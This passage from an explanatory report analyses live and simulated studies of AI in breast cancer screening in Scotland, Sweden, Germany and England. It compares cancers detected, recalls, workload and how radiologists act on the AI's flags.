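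| Additional review plus that replacement (main proposal) | Live and simulated | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Simulated | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |

The stable recall rate depends entirely on the simulated part. Routine reading recalled about 485 women. The simulation removes 59 of those recalls because the second reader, who first raised them, no longer sees the mammograms. None of the 59 women had cancer. The additional review then adds 55 recalls, which gives 485 − 59 + 55 = 481. In reality, the second reader did see those mammograms, the 59 women came back for tests, and recalls in Aberdeen went up by 55.

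The proposal is stronger because the researchers named it as their primary workflow before they collected any data, rather than picking it afterwards as the best of 17. The 90% confidence intervals are also reasonable, running from a 4.4% fall to a 2.9% rise in recalls and from a 5.5% to a 16.3% rise in detection.

The claim that no cancers would be lost is less certain. It is based on 106 cancers, and a sample of that size could show no losses even if the true loss were nearly 3%. A loss of that size would cancel about a quarter of the gain. The additional review could not find these women's cancers, because it covers only mammograms that the AI flags, and the AI would have scored theirs low.

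The simulation also assumes that readers would behave as they did before. A first reader who knows that only software will check their decision might recall more women to be safe. The second reader would see a much higher proportion of suspicious cases than usual, and might recall more women or fewer. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test such changes.

The 31% saving assumes that one person handles each additional review. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, because each reviewer adds about 6% to the routine number of readings. Aberdeen used two or three reviewers, so the evaluation didn't test the use of only one. A single reviewer might also make different decisions, as the Hungarian results suggest.

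A service that gave more weight to workload could choose stricter settings. Three of the other combinations would save 33% to 36% of readings with one reviewer and reduce recalls by 2.9% to 5.6%, but would find one or two fewer cancers than the main proposal. For managers, the more useful lesson may be that much of the benefit remains across a range of settings.

### What the universities announced

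The first public figure for the gain in cancers detected was 12%, in the University of Aberdeen's announcement *More breast cancers detected in first evaluation of breast screening AI*. The published paper, which covers the same 10,889 women, gives 10.4%, or 11 cancers on top of 106. A 12% gain would have meant about 13. The announcement gave no count of cancers, and the paper does not explain the change.

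The University of Aberdeen also reported that the evaluation showed no increase in the number of women called back unnecessarily. This is true only of the combined workflow, which no woman went through. In the live review, 44 women who did not have cancer were called back. The university made clear in its announcement that the workload saving came from a model, but not that the recall result did too.

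Both universities described most of the 11 extra cancers as "invasive and high grade", but only one of the seven invasive cancers was grade 3. Including the high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, four of the 11 were high grade.

Both also said the AI could shorten the wait for results from 14 days to three. This benefit was also modelled, and the paper gives no data on it. In the live part, the evaluation plan allowed a delay of up to 72 hours for the additional reviews.

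### Missing women and an old calibration

GEMINI's results cover fewer than two-thirds of the women who attended. The largest loss came from a coding error in an old IT system, which ended a radiographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI.

This probably did not distort the findings. Routine readers found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 among the women affected and 10.3 among the rest, and recall rates were also similar. The fault also put no one at risk, since two people still read every mammogram. It would be more disruptive under the combined workflow, because all 4,992 mammograms would need a second reader again, and a service that had already cut its reading hours might not have one.

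The evaluation excluded another 1,260 mammograms, about one in ten of those that remained, because Mia could not read them. Mia can read only a standard set of four views, one of each kind, and some women need extra pictures. Cancer may have been more common among these women. The published rates imply roughly 19 cancers in this group, or 15 per 1,000, compared with 9.7 per 1,000 among the women whose mammograms Mia read. Including the 1,260 mammograms lowers the gain in detection from 1.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 and the reduction in readings from 31% to about 28%.

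Earlier work at the same centre had shown that changing the X-ray machines or their software can shift Mia's scores, so the threshold may need resetting. Kheiron recommended recalibration before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented it. The team instead used thresholds from its earlier data and paused any further changes to the machines.

Mia would have recalled 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software update to the machines may explain the increase. Reviewers could notice the extra work this created. If the rate had fallen instead, Mia would have flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, and staff would have noticed only a lighter workload. A clinic that adopts the design should therefore track the AI's flag rate from the start.

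De Vries (2026) notes in *Reporting Summary* that the Grampian centre does not routinely record ethnicity, so the study cannot show whether the AI performed equally well for different ethnic groups.

### The EDITH trial

As of March 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI in the NHS breast screening programme because it considered the evidence insufficient. GEMINI adds to that evidence but had no randomised comparison group. A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), has one and is due to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres.

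According to its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial randomly assigns each clinic day to one of three groups. A separate random draw decides which AI system each centre uses.

- In the control group, two people read each mammogram as usual.
- In the first AI group, the AI replaces the second reader. It reads after one person has done so, and disagreements go to arbitration.
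- In the second AI group, the AI reads first and the readers see its result. Low-risk mammograms get one reader and high-risk ones get two. Those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Neither AI group repeats Aberdeen's live design, in which two people read every mammogram before anyone sees the AI's opinion. The rule for very high scores comes closest, since another person must look even if the readers would have cleared the woman, but those readers already know what the AI found. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), each centre also has a short set-up phase to check the system and let staff get used to it. During this phase, two people read as usual and may take the AI's result into account.

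GEMINI can be judged against the targets of the EDITH trial, which counts one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and accepts at most two extra recalls per 1,000. Aberdeen's additional review reached the first target, with 1.0 extra cancer per 1,000, but its 5.1 extra recalls per 1,000 were more than double the limit. The Hungarian clinic's live phase, with 3.0 extra recalls per 1,000, would also have exceeded it. GEMINI's main proposal meets both targets only when the simulated savings are included. If British screening officials apply the same targets when they decide on a national policy, an additional review alone would probably fail.

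The design addresses several of GEMINI's weaknesses. Women whose mammograms the AI cannot read stay in their assigned group for analysis, so the results will describe the whole programme. The researchers will compare outcomes by ethnicity, age and breast density. They will also study how readers behave, including the time they spend and the effect of different AI thresholds, and will follow the women for interval cancers.

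The trial started late. The UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported a plan to start that April with five AI systems. The register later listed a start date of May 2026. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Four AI systems remain, and NHS England expects the other sites to open over the coming months, according to its *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

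NHS England stresses that most mammograms could need only one specialist, which would free up hundreds of staff. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, sees real potential but warns that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030 and that the trial will not quickly fix the shortage. Recruitment is scheduled to run until November 2028. Counting interval cancers takes another three years, so the trial cannot show before late 2031 whether either use of AI leaves fewer women with a cancer that screening missed.

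## Sweden: AI flags sent to a group discussion in ScreenTrustCAD

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD lets us compare how reviewers treat flags from the AI with how they treat flags from radiologists. From April 2021 to June 2022, Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm sent every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI flagged to the same kind of consensus discussion. The reviews in Hungary and Aberdeen don't allow this comparison because the additional reviewers judged only mammograms that the AI had flagged. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's main results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74.

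### How the trial worked

Two radiologists and the AI, Insight MMG from the South Korean company Lunit, read each mammogram without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* used a similar discussion. In Stockholm, the two radiologists could see the AI's score and its outline of each suspicious area. They were whichever of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists were free, so one of them might already have cleared the same mammogram.

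The radiologists in the discussion could also see the AI's result when only a human had raised the flag, which makes the trial harder to interpret than Aberdeen's. They might drop a colleague's suspicion because the AI score was low, or keep one they would otherwise have dismissed because the score was high. Both kinds of decision count as part of ordinary double reading. Cancers like the four that an arbitrator had dismissed in Aberdeen would count in Stockholm as the radiologists' own finds, so the trial may understate what the AI adds. It may also overstate it, if low AI scores led the radiologists to dismiss cancers that a colleague had spotted.

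Before the trial, the researchers used 6,625 older mammograms to set the AI's threshold at the score where one radiologist plus the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. The actual gain was 4%, which again shows how poorly old images predict live results. The threshold was fairly strict. In the trial, 3.4% of women were flagged by the AI alone, compared with 7.4% in Hungary's live phase and 12.4% in Aberdeen.

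### What the AI's flags added

Because every mammogram had all three readers, Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 | 15.3% |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 | 15.7% |
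| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 | 16.8% |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 | 28.6% |

Adding the AI to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found by 8% and recalls by 5%. The 19 extra cancers required 1,898 more discussions and 87 more recalls, or about 100 discussions and 4.6 recalls per extra cancer. These figures are close to those in Hungary and Aberdeen, though each discussion occupied two radiologists.

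The gain per 1,000 women was much smaller, at 0.3 cancers. There was less cancer to find. A third of the women were in their forties, and double reading found only 4.5 cancers per 1,000, under half the Aberdeen rate. The stricter threshold probably also reduced the gain. Stockholm's 1.6 extra recalls per 1,000 would be acceptable under the British EDITH trial's targets, but its gain in detection would fall well short of them.

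In all 19 cases, the AI had marked the place where the biopsy later found cancer. Eight of the 19 (42%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, compared with 22% of the cancers that the two radiologists flagged. Some of these eight might never have caused harm. But in five of the other cases, two experienced radiologists had cleared an invasive cancer that was larger than 2 centimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes.

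In the same table, one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and adding a second radiologist brought the total to 269. The eight extra cancers took another 55,581 readings and 160 recalls, or about 7,000 readings and 20 recalls each. The Dutch second reader, working without AI, needed about a sixth as many readings and just over a third as many recalls per cancer. Eight is a small number, but even with twice as many extra cancers, the second radiologist in Stockholm would have been far less productive than the Dutch one.

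The hospital chose the cheaper combination. According to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*, its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog. In June 2023, the AI replaced one of the two first readers. Nicholls reports that recalls have since fallen by 26% and detection has risen by 12%. The rise in detection is doubtful. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) gives earlier figures of 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women before the change and 5.5 after it. But the article's own counts, 93 cancers in 16,217 women and 154 in 26,629, work out at 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000.

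### Who raised the flag

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) later sorted the flagged mammograms by who had flagged them.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
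| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

When only one reader had flagged a mammogram, the group was three times as likely to recall the woman if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. Yet the women it recalled were more than six times as likely to have cancer if the flag came from the AI. With two flags, the group also recalled more women when both came from radiologists, but only one in 40 of them had cancer, compared with one in four when one flag came from the AI.

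The cancers in this table add up to 235, not the 269 that the researchers reported in 2023. The later analysis covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than before, and its abstract does not explain why. If the researchers simply removed 590 women and changed nothing else, the two sets of totals imply that 513 of those women had been flagged, 363 recalled and 34 diagnosed with cancer. Rates that high suggest women who had reported a lump, whom a radiologist might send on whatever the mammogram showed. The 2023 paper included a separate check on the effect of such women, but this explanation is a guess. (The recalls in the table also add up to 1,353, while the abstract gives 1,348.)

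The discrepancy barely affects the comparison, because the 2023 totals imply 1,898 flags from the AI alone, 87 recalls and the same 19 cancers. Those totals also show the same contrast on a larger scale, with 246 cancers found in 861 recalls of women the AI had flagged and 23 in 855 recalls without an AI flag.

### Did the radiologists trust the AI too little?

The researchers suspect that the radiologists relied less on the AI than on one another, which could hide part of the AI's benefit (AuntMinnie, *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*). In 2023 they had suggested that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the group less likely to recall a woman. Lunit (2025), which had reimbursed the hospital's costs for the trial, announced a "trust gap", saying that its AI had identified more cancers but that radiologists had recalled fewer of those cases. The trial can't show this,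 because only women who were recalled had the tests that would reveal a cancer.

A high PPV means that a high share of the women recalled after the discussion had cancer. It is poor evidence that the discussion should have recalled more women. If radiologists require stronger signs of cancer before they act on an AI flag, the weakest cases drop out and the PPV rises. Whether they require too much depends on how many of the flagged women they don't recall have cancer.

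The discussion could have produced these figures without distrusting the AI or holding its flags to a stricter standard, as an example with invented chances shows. Suppose that the discussion recalled every woman whose chance of cancer it put at 3% or more, whoever had raised the flag. Suppose also that 1,800 of the AI's 1,886 flags looked like plain false alarms, such as the calcified arteries and unchanged shadows in Aberdeen, and had a 0.1% chance of cancer, while the other 86 were striking and had a 22% chance. Finally, suppose that 1,595 of the flags from a single radiologist had a 0.1% chance and the other 263 had a 3.4% chance. This rule would then produce the recall rates and PPVs in the table, and the discussion would clear about two women with cancer in each group.

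Distrust of the AI could also have led the radiologists to miss cancers. If the discussion had recalled women flagged by the AI alone as often as those flagged by one radiologist alone, it would have recalled about 181 more women. If 22% of them had cancer, the same rate as among the 86 it did recall, that would be 40 more cancers. At 3.4% it would be six, and at 0.1% probably none. The highest figure is unlikely, since the radiologists presumably recalled the most suspicious cases first, but the range can't be narrowed much further from the published data.

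The comparison also doesn't isolate the radiologists' attitude to the AI. Two radiologists had cleared each mammogram that only the AI flagged, while just one had cleared each mammogram that only a single radiologist flagged. The mammograms flagged only by the AI will therefore often contain less for a human to see, and the researchers accept that less obvious signs, rather than mistrust, might explain their lower recall rate.

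The radiologists may instead have trusted one another too much. They recalled 623 women whom the AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers, so 605 women had a false alarm. That is nearly half of all recalls in the analysis. Treating human flags more strictly might have spared many of these women a recall, at the risk of missing some of the 18 cancers. If a clinic wants to correct the imbalance, telling radiologists to accept more AI flags would add recalls, while telling them to question one another more would remove some.

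The radiologists in the discussion chose well among the AI's flags. Of the 86 women they recalled, 19 had cancer. Picking 86 of the flagged women at random would have found about three with cancer, even if the radiologists overruled the AI on as many as 40 women who had it. It is less clear how much this reflects their own judgement, because they could see the AI's scores, and recalling only the women with the highest scores might have worked nearly as well. Recall rates at each score would help to settle this. One case suggests that the radiologists did more than follow the score. AuntMinnie shows the mammogram of a 49-year-old woman with a 6-millimetre invasive cancer, whom they recalled although her AI score of 54 was just above the threshold of 53.4.

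### The women who were not recalled

The discussion overruled 1,800 flags that came from the AI alone. In 2023 Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women in the trial for 23 months and look for interval cancers that a reader had flagged and the discussion had dismissed. Dembrower told a radiology congress in December 2024 that she expected results by June 2025. The team does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, four and a half years after the last woman was screened. English researchers have done this kind of follow-up. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that arbitrators overruled the AI on some cancers that surfaced later.

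When the Stockholm results come, they can show how many of the women whose flags were overruled had cancer, and whether an AI flag was more likely to be correct than a radiologist's. They will not show which combination of readers leaves the fewest interval cancers, because all three readers assessed every woman's mammograms.

Some cancers will almost certainly turn up among the 1,800, and that alone would not prove the radiologists wrong. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish study of three AI systems on old mammograms. Two years before diagnosis, the systems flagged up to 39% of the women who went on to have cancer, at a setting that also flagged 10% of healthy women. Such early signs may be too faint for an ultrasound or a biopsy to confirm. A fairer test is whether the later cancers cluster among women the radiologists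 could have picked out. Of the women they recalled on a single radiologist's flag, only 3.4% had cancer. If 5% or 10% of the overruled women with the highest AI scores later had a cancer at the marked spot, the radiologists would have been stricter with the AI than with a colleague.

Twenty-three months of follow-up is also too short, because it ends just before the next two-yearly screen and so leaves out next-round cancers. Van Winkel and colleagues warn that AI flags that first look like false alarms can prove relevant with longer follow-up (reported in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). But counting next-round cancers in Stockholm would tend to make the AI's overruled flags look better than they were. Most women from the trial were due back after June 2023, when the same AI had become one of the two first readers. It would probably flag again the cancers it had flagged in 2021, so they would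 be found, but it might again miss those it had missed.

When the sign on a mammogram is too faint for people to judge, further discussion of the same image may not help much. The ScreenTrustMRI trial instead tested MRI in women with clear mammograms whom an AI system rated as high risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had an MRI as among those who did not. That AI predicted a woman's risk of cancer rather than flagging suspicious mammograms, so the result may not apply to the 1,800 overruled flags. Still, it gives clinics a reason to test MRI for the flags that radiologists find hardest to judge.

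## Germany: AI as third reader in Gelsenkirchen

Radiologists in the German study recalled a much larger share of the women flagged only by the AI than radiologists in Hungary, Aberdeen and Stockholm did, and far fewer of those women had cancer. Thomas Lehnen, Doris Polenske and colleagues ran the study from August 2023 to February 2024 at the six sites of their own screening unit in Gelsenkirchen. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) gives the results for 15,356 women, whose average age was 59.

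Two of the unit's ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each suspicious region from 1 to 100. If any region scored 60 or more, the mammogram got the top risk score of 10, which counted as an AI flag. Every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion between two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's result.

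These discussions are a normal part of German screening. The G-BA (2026), the federal committee that decides what public health insurance covers, requires in its screening guideline that two doctors read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, they decide together with the programme director, who is responsible for the decision and carries out the further tests. The study could therefore use the existing meetings, but it added many cases to them.

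### The cost of ten more cancers

| | Two readers | Two readers plus AI | Added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms discussed | 1,403 (9.1%) | 2,264 (14.7%) | 861 |
| Women recalled | 689 (4.5%) | 838 (5.5%) | 149 |
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 10 |
| PPV of recall | 15.2% | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| Discussions per cancer | 13 | 20 | 86 |
| Recalls per cancer | 6.6 | 7.3 | 14.9 |

The AI raised detection by 9.5%, from 6.8 to 7.5 cancers per 1,000 women. Each extra cancer detected took 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls, as the third column shows. Lehnen and colleagues report the totals behind the first two columns but not the figures in the third.

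The PPV of recall fell by only 1.5 percentage points, which makes the extra recalls look almost as accurate as the ordinary ones. In fact they were less than half as accurate. The average hardly moved because the extra recalls were only 18% of the total:

(689 × 15.2% + 149 × 6.7%) ÷ 838 = 13.7%

False alarms rose by 24%, from 584 to 723. One woman in 110 had a false alarm because of the AI, compared with one in 247 in Aberdeen and one in 431 in Hungary's live phase. Extra recalls came to almost ten per 1,000 women, nearly five times the EDITH trial's limit.

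Each discussion also took up the time of three people. If each person's look at a mammogram counts as a reading, the AI's flags added about 2,600 readings to the usual 30,700, an increase of 8%.

Across Germany, screening led to 125,892 recalls and found 19,439 cancers in 2023, according to Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie's *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2023* (2025), the annual report of the programme's coordinating body. If both figures rose by the same percentages as in Gelsenkirchen, screening would find about 1,850 more cancers a year and recall about 27,000 more women. The recall rate for women who had attended before would rise from 2.8% to about 3.4%, which is below the European limit of 5% but above the recommended 3%.

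### A discussion that overruled fewer flags

Subtracting the published totals from one another shows how the discussion treated flags from each source.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7% |
| One or both radiologists, not AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1% |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 | 33.5% |

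In Aberdeen, Stockholm and the live phase in Hungary, reviewers recalled only 4% to 5% of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, and 20% to 23% of those recalled had cancer. Gelsenkirchen recalled about four times that share, and the proportion of recalled women who had cancer was a third as high. Yet it reviewed 86 flags for each extra cancer found, only slightly fewer than the 100 to 122 elsewhere.

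This suggests that reviewers who accept more of the AI's flags mostly add false alarms. It is also some evidence that the Stockholm radiologists did not miss many cancers by trusting the AI too little. The comparison is rough, because the software, thresholds and women screened all differed. If Transpara's flags were less accurate than the other systems', the German radiologists may have needed the extra recalls to find as many cancers.

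The paper does not explain why the radiologists recalled so many women after discussion. Automation bias is one possibility, but they were even more willing to recall women whom only a colleague had flagged, and those recalls were less than half as likely to find cancer. A generally low threshold for recall fits the figures better. This is speculation, but the programme director may also prefer to settle doubts with an ultrasound, since the director both answers for missed cancers and performs the tests.

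In discussion, the radiologists chose among the AI's flags better than chance. A random 149 of the 861 women would have included about two of the ten who turned out to have cancer. But as in Stockholm, the radiologists could see the AI's result in every discussion, which may have influenced both these choices and the count of 105 cancers credited to double reading.

### Slow-growing cancers and aggressive ones

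Nine of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged were invasive, and one was ductal carcinoma in situ. All nine invasive cancers were "Luminal-A-like", a label for tumours that tend to grow slowly. Their cells have hormone receptors and do not have excess HER2, a protein that drives growth. Few of the cells are dividing, as measured by the marker Ki-67. The study set the limit at 20% of cells, and the nine cancers ranged from 8% to 16%. None was grade 3 or had spread to the lymph nodes.

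This makes overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, a concern. But slow-growing cancers can still be harmful, and one of the nine still measured more than 2 centimetres after drug treatment to shrink it before surgery. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with several tumours in the same breast. The AI only just flagged her mammogram, with a region score of 64.

Five of the nine are purely lobular cancers in the paper's list, although the number given in its text is four. Lobular cancers often grow in thin strands instead of forming a lump, so they can be hard to see on a mammogram. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 lobular cancers in the study, while the average radiologist flagged seven. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also found that human first readers missed a disproportionate share of lobular cancers, which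 were 16% of all the cancers but six of the 15 missed.

The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including one in a woman whose other breast it flagged. Four of the 13 were triple-negative, meaning their cells lack hormone receptors and HER2. *Artificial Intelligence in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* describes this type as aggressive, prone to early recurrence and often hard to see on mammograms. One of the four was in a 65-year-old woman. Only one of her two readers spotted it, and the AI gave her mammogram a risk score of 2 out of 10.

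The next table compares the AI with one radiologist and with two. The last column follows from the paper's list of cancers that only the AI found.

| Type of cancer | Total | Flagged by AI | Flagged by the average radiologist | Flagged by at least one of two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal-A-like | 59 | 53 | 40 | 50 |
| Other invasive | 40 | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| Triple-negative (included in "other invasive") | 12 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
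| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 16 | 14 | about 11 | 15 |

The AI's strength with slow-growing cancers is probably real. If its nine extra invasive cancers had been drawn at random from the 99 in the study, the chance of all nine being Luminal-A-like would have been less than 1 in 100. Its weakness with triple-negative cancers is less certain. Thirteen cancers chosen at random would include four or more triple-negative ones about 3 times in 100, and the paper examined several other subgroups where a pattern could also have appeared by chance. The AI found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers, only two fewer than the average radiologist.

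Other software may miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which human readers and Lunit's AI had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those that humans missed. In Gelsenkirchen, by contrast, Transpara flagged 36 of the 39 cancers that measured up to 10 millimetres, while the average radiologist flagged 28.

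### Is the second radiologist still worth having?

Lehnen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists. They averaged the results of all ten readers. One radiologist plus the AI would have found 111 of the 115 cancers, or 110 by other figures in the paper. (The average seems to have been 110.5, rounded both ways.)

| First readers | Discussed | Recalled | Cancers found |
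|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 1,848 | 704 | 110–111 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI would have found about five more cancers than ordinary double reading, with only 15 more recalls and 15,356 fewer human readings. Keeping the second radiologist alongside the AI would have found another four or five cancers, with about 3,400 more readings and 30 more recalls for each additional cancer. As in Stockholm, once the AI is in place, the second radiologist seems to add a lot of work for few extra cancers.

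The type of cancer matters as much as the number. The paper's averages imply that the remaining radiologist would have caught three of the four triple-negative cancers that the AI missed. The four or five lost cancers would therefore have included about one triple-negative cancer, two or three Luminal-A-like ones and one ductal carcinoma in situ. Missing the triple-negative cancer could well do more harm than missing any of the others, because it may spread before the next screen.

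Lehnen and colleagues conclude that human readers remain essential because AI may miss aggressive cancers. The results support this for the first radiologist, since the AI alone would have missed a third of the triple-negative cancers. The case for the second radiologist depends on roughly one such cancer among 15,356 women, which is too few to show whether a second radiologist is needed. Lehnen and colleagues also note that Sweden's MASAI trial found more slow-growing and more aggressive cancers, even though only one person read each low-risk mammogram.

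The calculation also assumes that a radiologist would read the same way without a human colleague. German clinics cannot yet test this in routine screening because the screening guideline still requires two doctors. Another AI product, Vara, nevertheless received European certification as an independent second reader in October 2025, according to Colbert, Druga and colleagues (2026), in *Vertrauenswürdige KI im Gesundheitswesen*.

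### A threshold chosen after the fact

Eight of the 13 cancers that the AI missed had a risk score of 9, just below the threshold. After seeing the results, the researchers tried a rule that would also flag mammograms with a score of 9 if the AI had marked a mass. The rule would drop mammograms with a score of 10 if the AI had marked only calcium specks with a region score below 75. None of the mammograms it dropped had led to a cancer diagnosis.

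Under the new rule, the AI would have flagged 107 of the known cancers instead of 102. This would not have helped any of the women in the study, because the radiologists had already found the additional cancers. Any benefit would have to come from cancers with a score of 9 that everyone missed, and the study has no data on those.

Even with the calcium cases removed, the number of AI flags rises from 1,223 to 1,759, which is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that dropping those cases might offset the extra work. Radiologists would already have sent some of these mammograms to discussion, though. The rule was also chosen to fit these results, so it needs a test on other women. The part of the rule that drops calcium cases seems more promising for a clinic with too many false alarms, but the paper does not report how many discussions or recalls that part alone would have prevented.

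### Follow-up and approval

The researchers did not calculate in advance how many women they needed. This matters little for the overall gain, which they estimate at between about 5% and 17%, but the comparisons of cancer types have too few cases. They also marked trial registration and access to a protocol as "not applicable" on the study's reporting checklist, so outsiders cannot check which analyses they planned beforehand. Unlike Kheiron's staff in Hungary, they declare no ties to companies with an interest in the results, though they were evaluating their own screening unit.

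A larger gap is that the study did not track interval and next-round cancers. As in Hungary, this inflates the reported sensitivity, which is 100% for two radiologists plus AI. The paper also cites insurance data suggesting that German screening detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If double reading in Gelsenkirchen had the same detection rate, the 105 cancers it found imply that it missed about 45. The AI helped to find ten of these. Some of the rest may have been in the 712 women whom only the AI had flagged and who were not recalled after discussion.

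In November 2025, the impartial members of the G-BA wrote that they expected the environment ministry, which oversees radiation protection, to consider adding AI to double reading (G-BA, 2025). If the proposal passes a preliminary review, a scientific assessment would follow. The Gelsenkirchen unit could contribute better evidence to that assessment than the published study contains. The women in the study were due back between August 2025 and February 2026, so the unit should now be able to count the cancers that appeared among those 712 women. The software has been updated since the study, which used version 1.7.3 of Transpara. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes Norwegian research that used version 2.1.

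## England: what arbitrators do with the AI's correct flags

None of the live studies has reported what happened to the women whose AI flags the radiologists overruled. Lucy Warren, Jenny Venton and colleagues came closer to an answer in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) by studying old mammograms from two London screening centres, where the later cancers were already on record. They took screens mostly from 2016 and counted every cancer diagnosed in the next 39 months. England screens women every three years, so that period covers both interval cancers and next-round cancers.

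In this study, Google's AI replaced the second reader, so only one person had cleared a mammogram that the AI alone flagged, rather than two as in Hungary and Aberdeen. The study therefore doesn't test an additional review after two readers, but the arbitrators' task was otherwise much like an additional reviewer's. They could see the AI's marks and knew that a colleague had judged the woman clear, and they had to decide whether to recall her.

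The work is part of AIMS (Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening), a research programme funded by a British government grant. Google staff are among the authors.

### Two centres, two arbitration rules

The researchers drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each centre. They left out 4,354 whose mammograms the AI could not process, for instance because of implants or extra views, and 44 with poor records. They compared two workflows for the remaining 45,602. The human arm used both readers' original decisions, while the AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's.

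Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, then arbitrated afresh in both arms. They averaged 13.5 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Google gave them a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome. In the study, each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks. Their decisions had no effect on any patient.

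The first centre sent only disagreements to arbitration. At the second, an arbitration panel checked every mammogram that either reader wanted to recall, even when both agreed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* says some English centres use this rule to hold down recalls. The rule may change how people read. Between them, the two readers at the second centre flagged 11.2% of the women who stayed free of cancer, compared with 6.4% at the first. After arbitration, the two centres' false alarm rates were almost the same.

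| | Centre 1: disagreements only | Centre 2: every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations with two human readers | 891 (3.9%) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
| Arbitrations with AI as second reader | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Change | +142% | +22% |

First and second readings fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose mammograms would still need two human readers. Warren and colleagues put the saving in total reading time at 36% for the first centre and 44% for the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But on that assumption, their counts give about 31% at each centre. The lower figure is probably right, because Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption for five English services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* and calculated a saving of 32%.

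### How arbitration removed most of the gain

The table shows how many women with cancer each arm flagged before arbitration and how many it recalled afterwards. The numbers are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues published.

| When the cancer surfaced | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352 (100%) | 326 (92.6%) | 349 (99.1%) | 325 (92.3%) |
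| Before the next screen (interval) | 136 | 21 (15.4%) | 8 (5.9%) | 44 (32.4%) | 12 (8.8%) |
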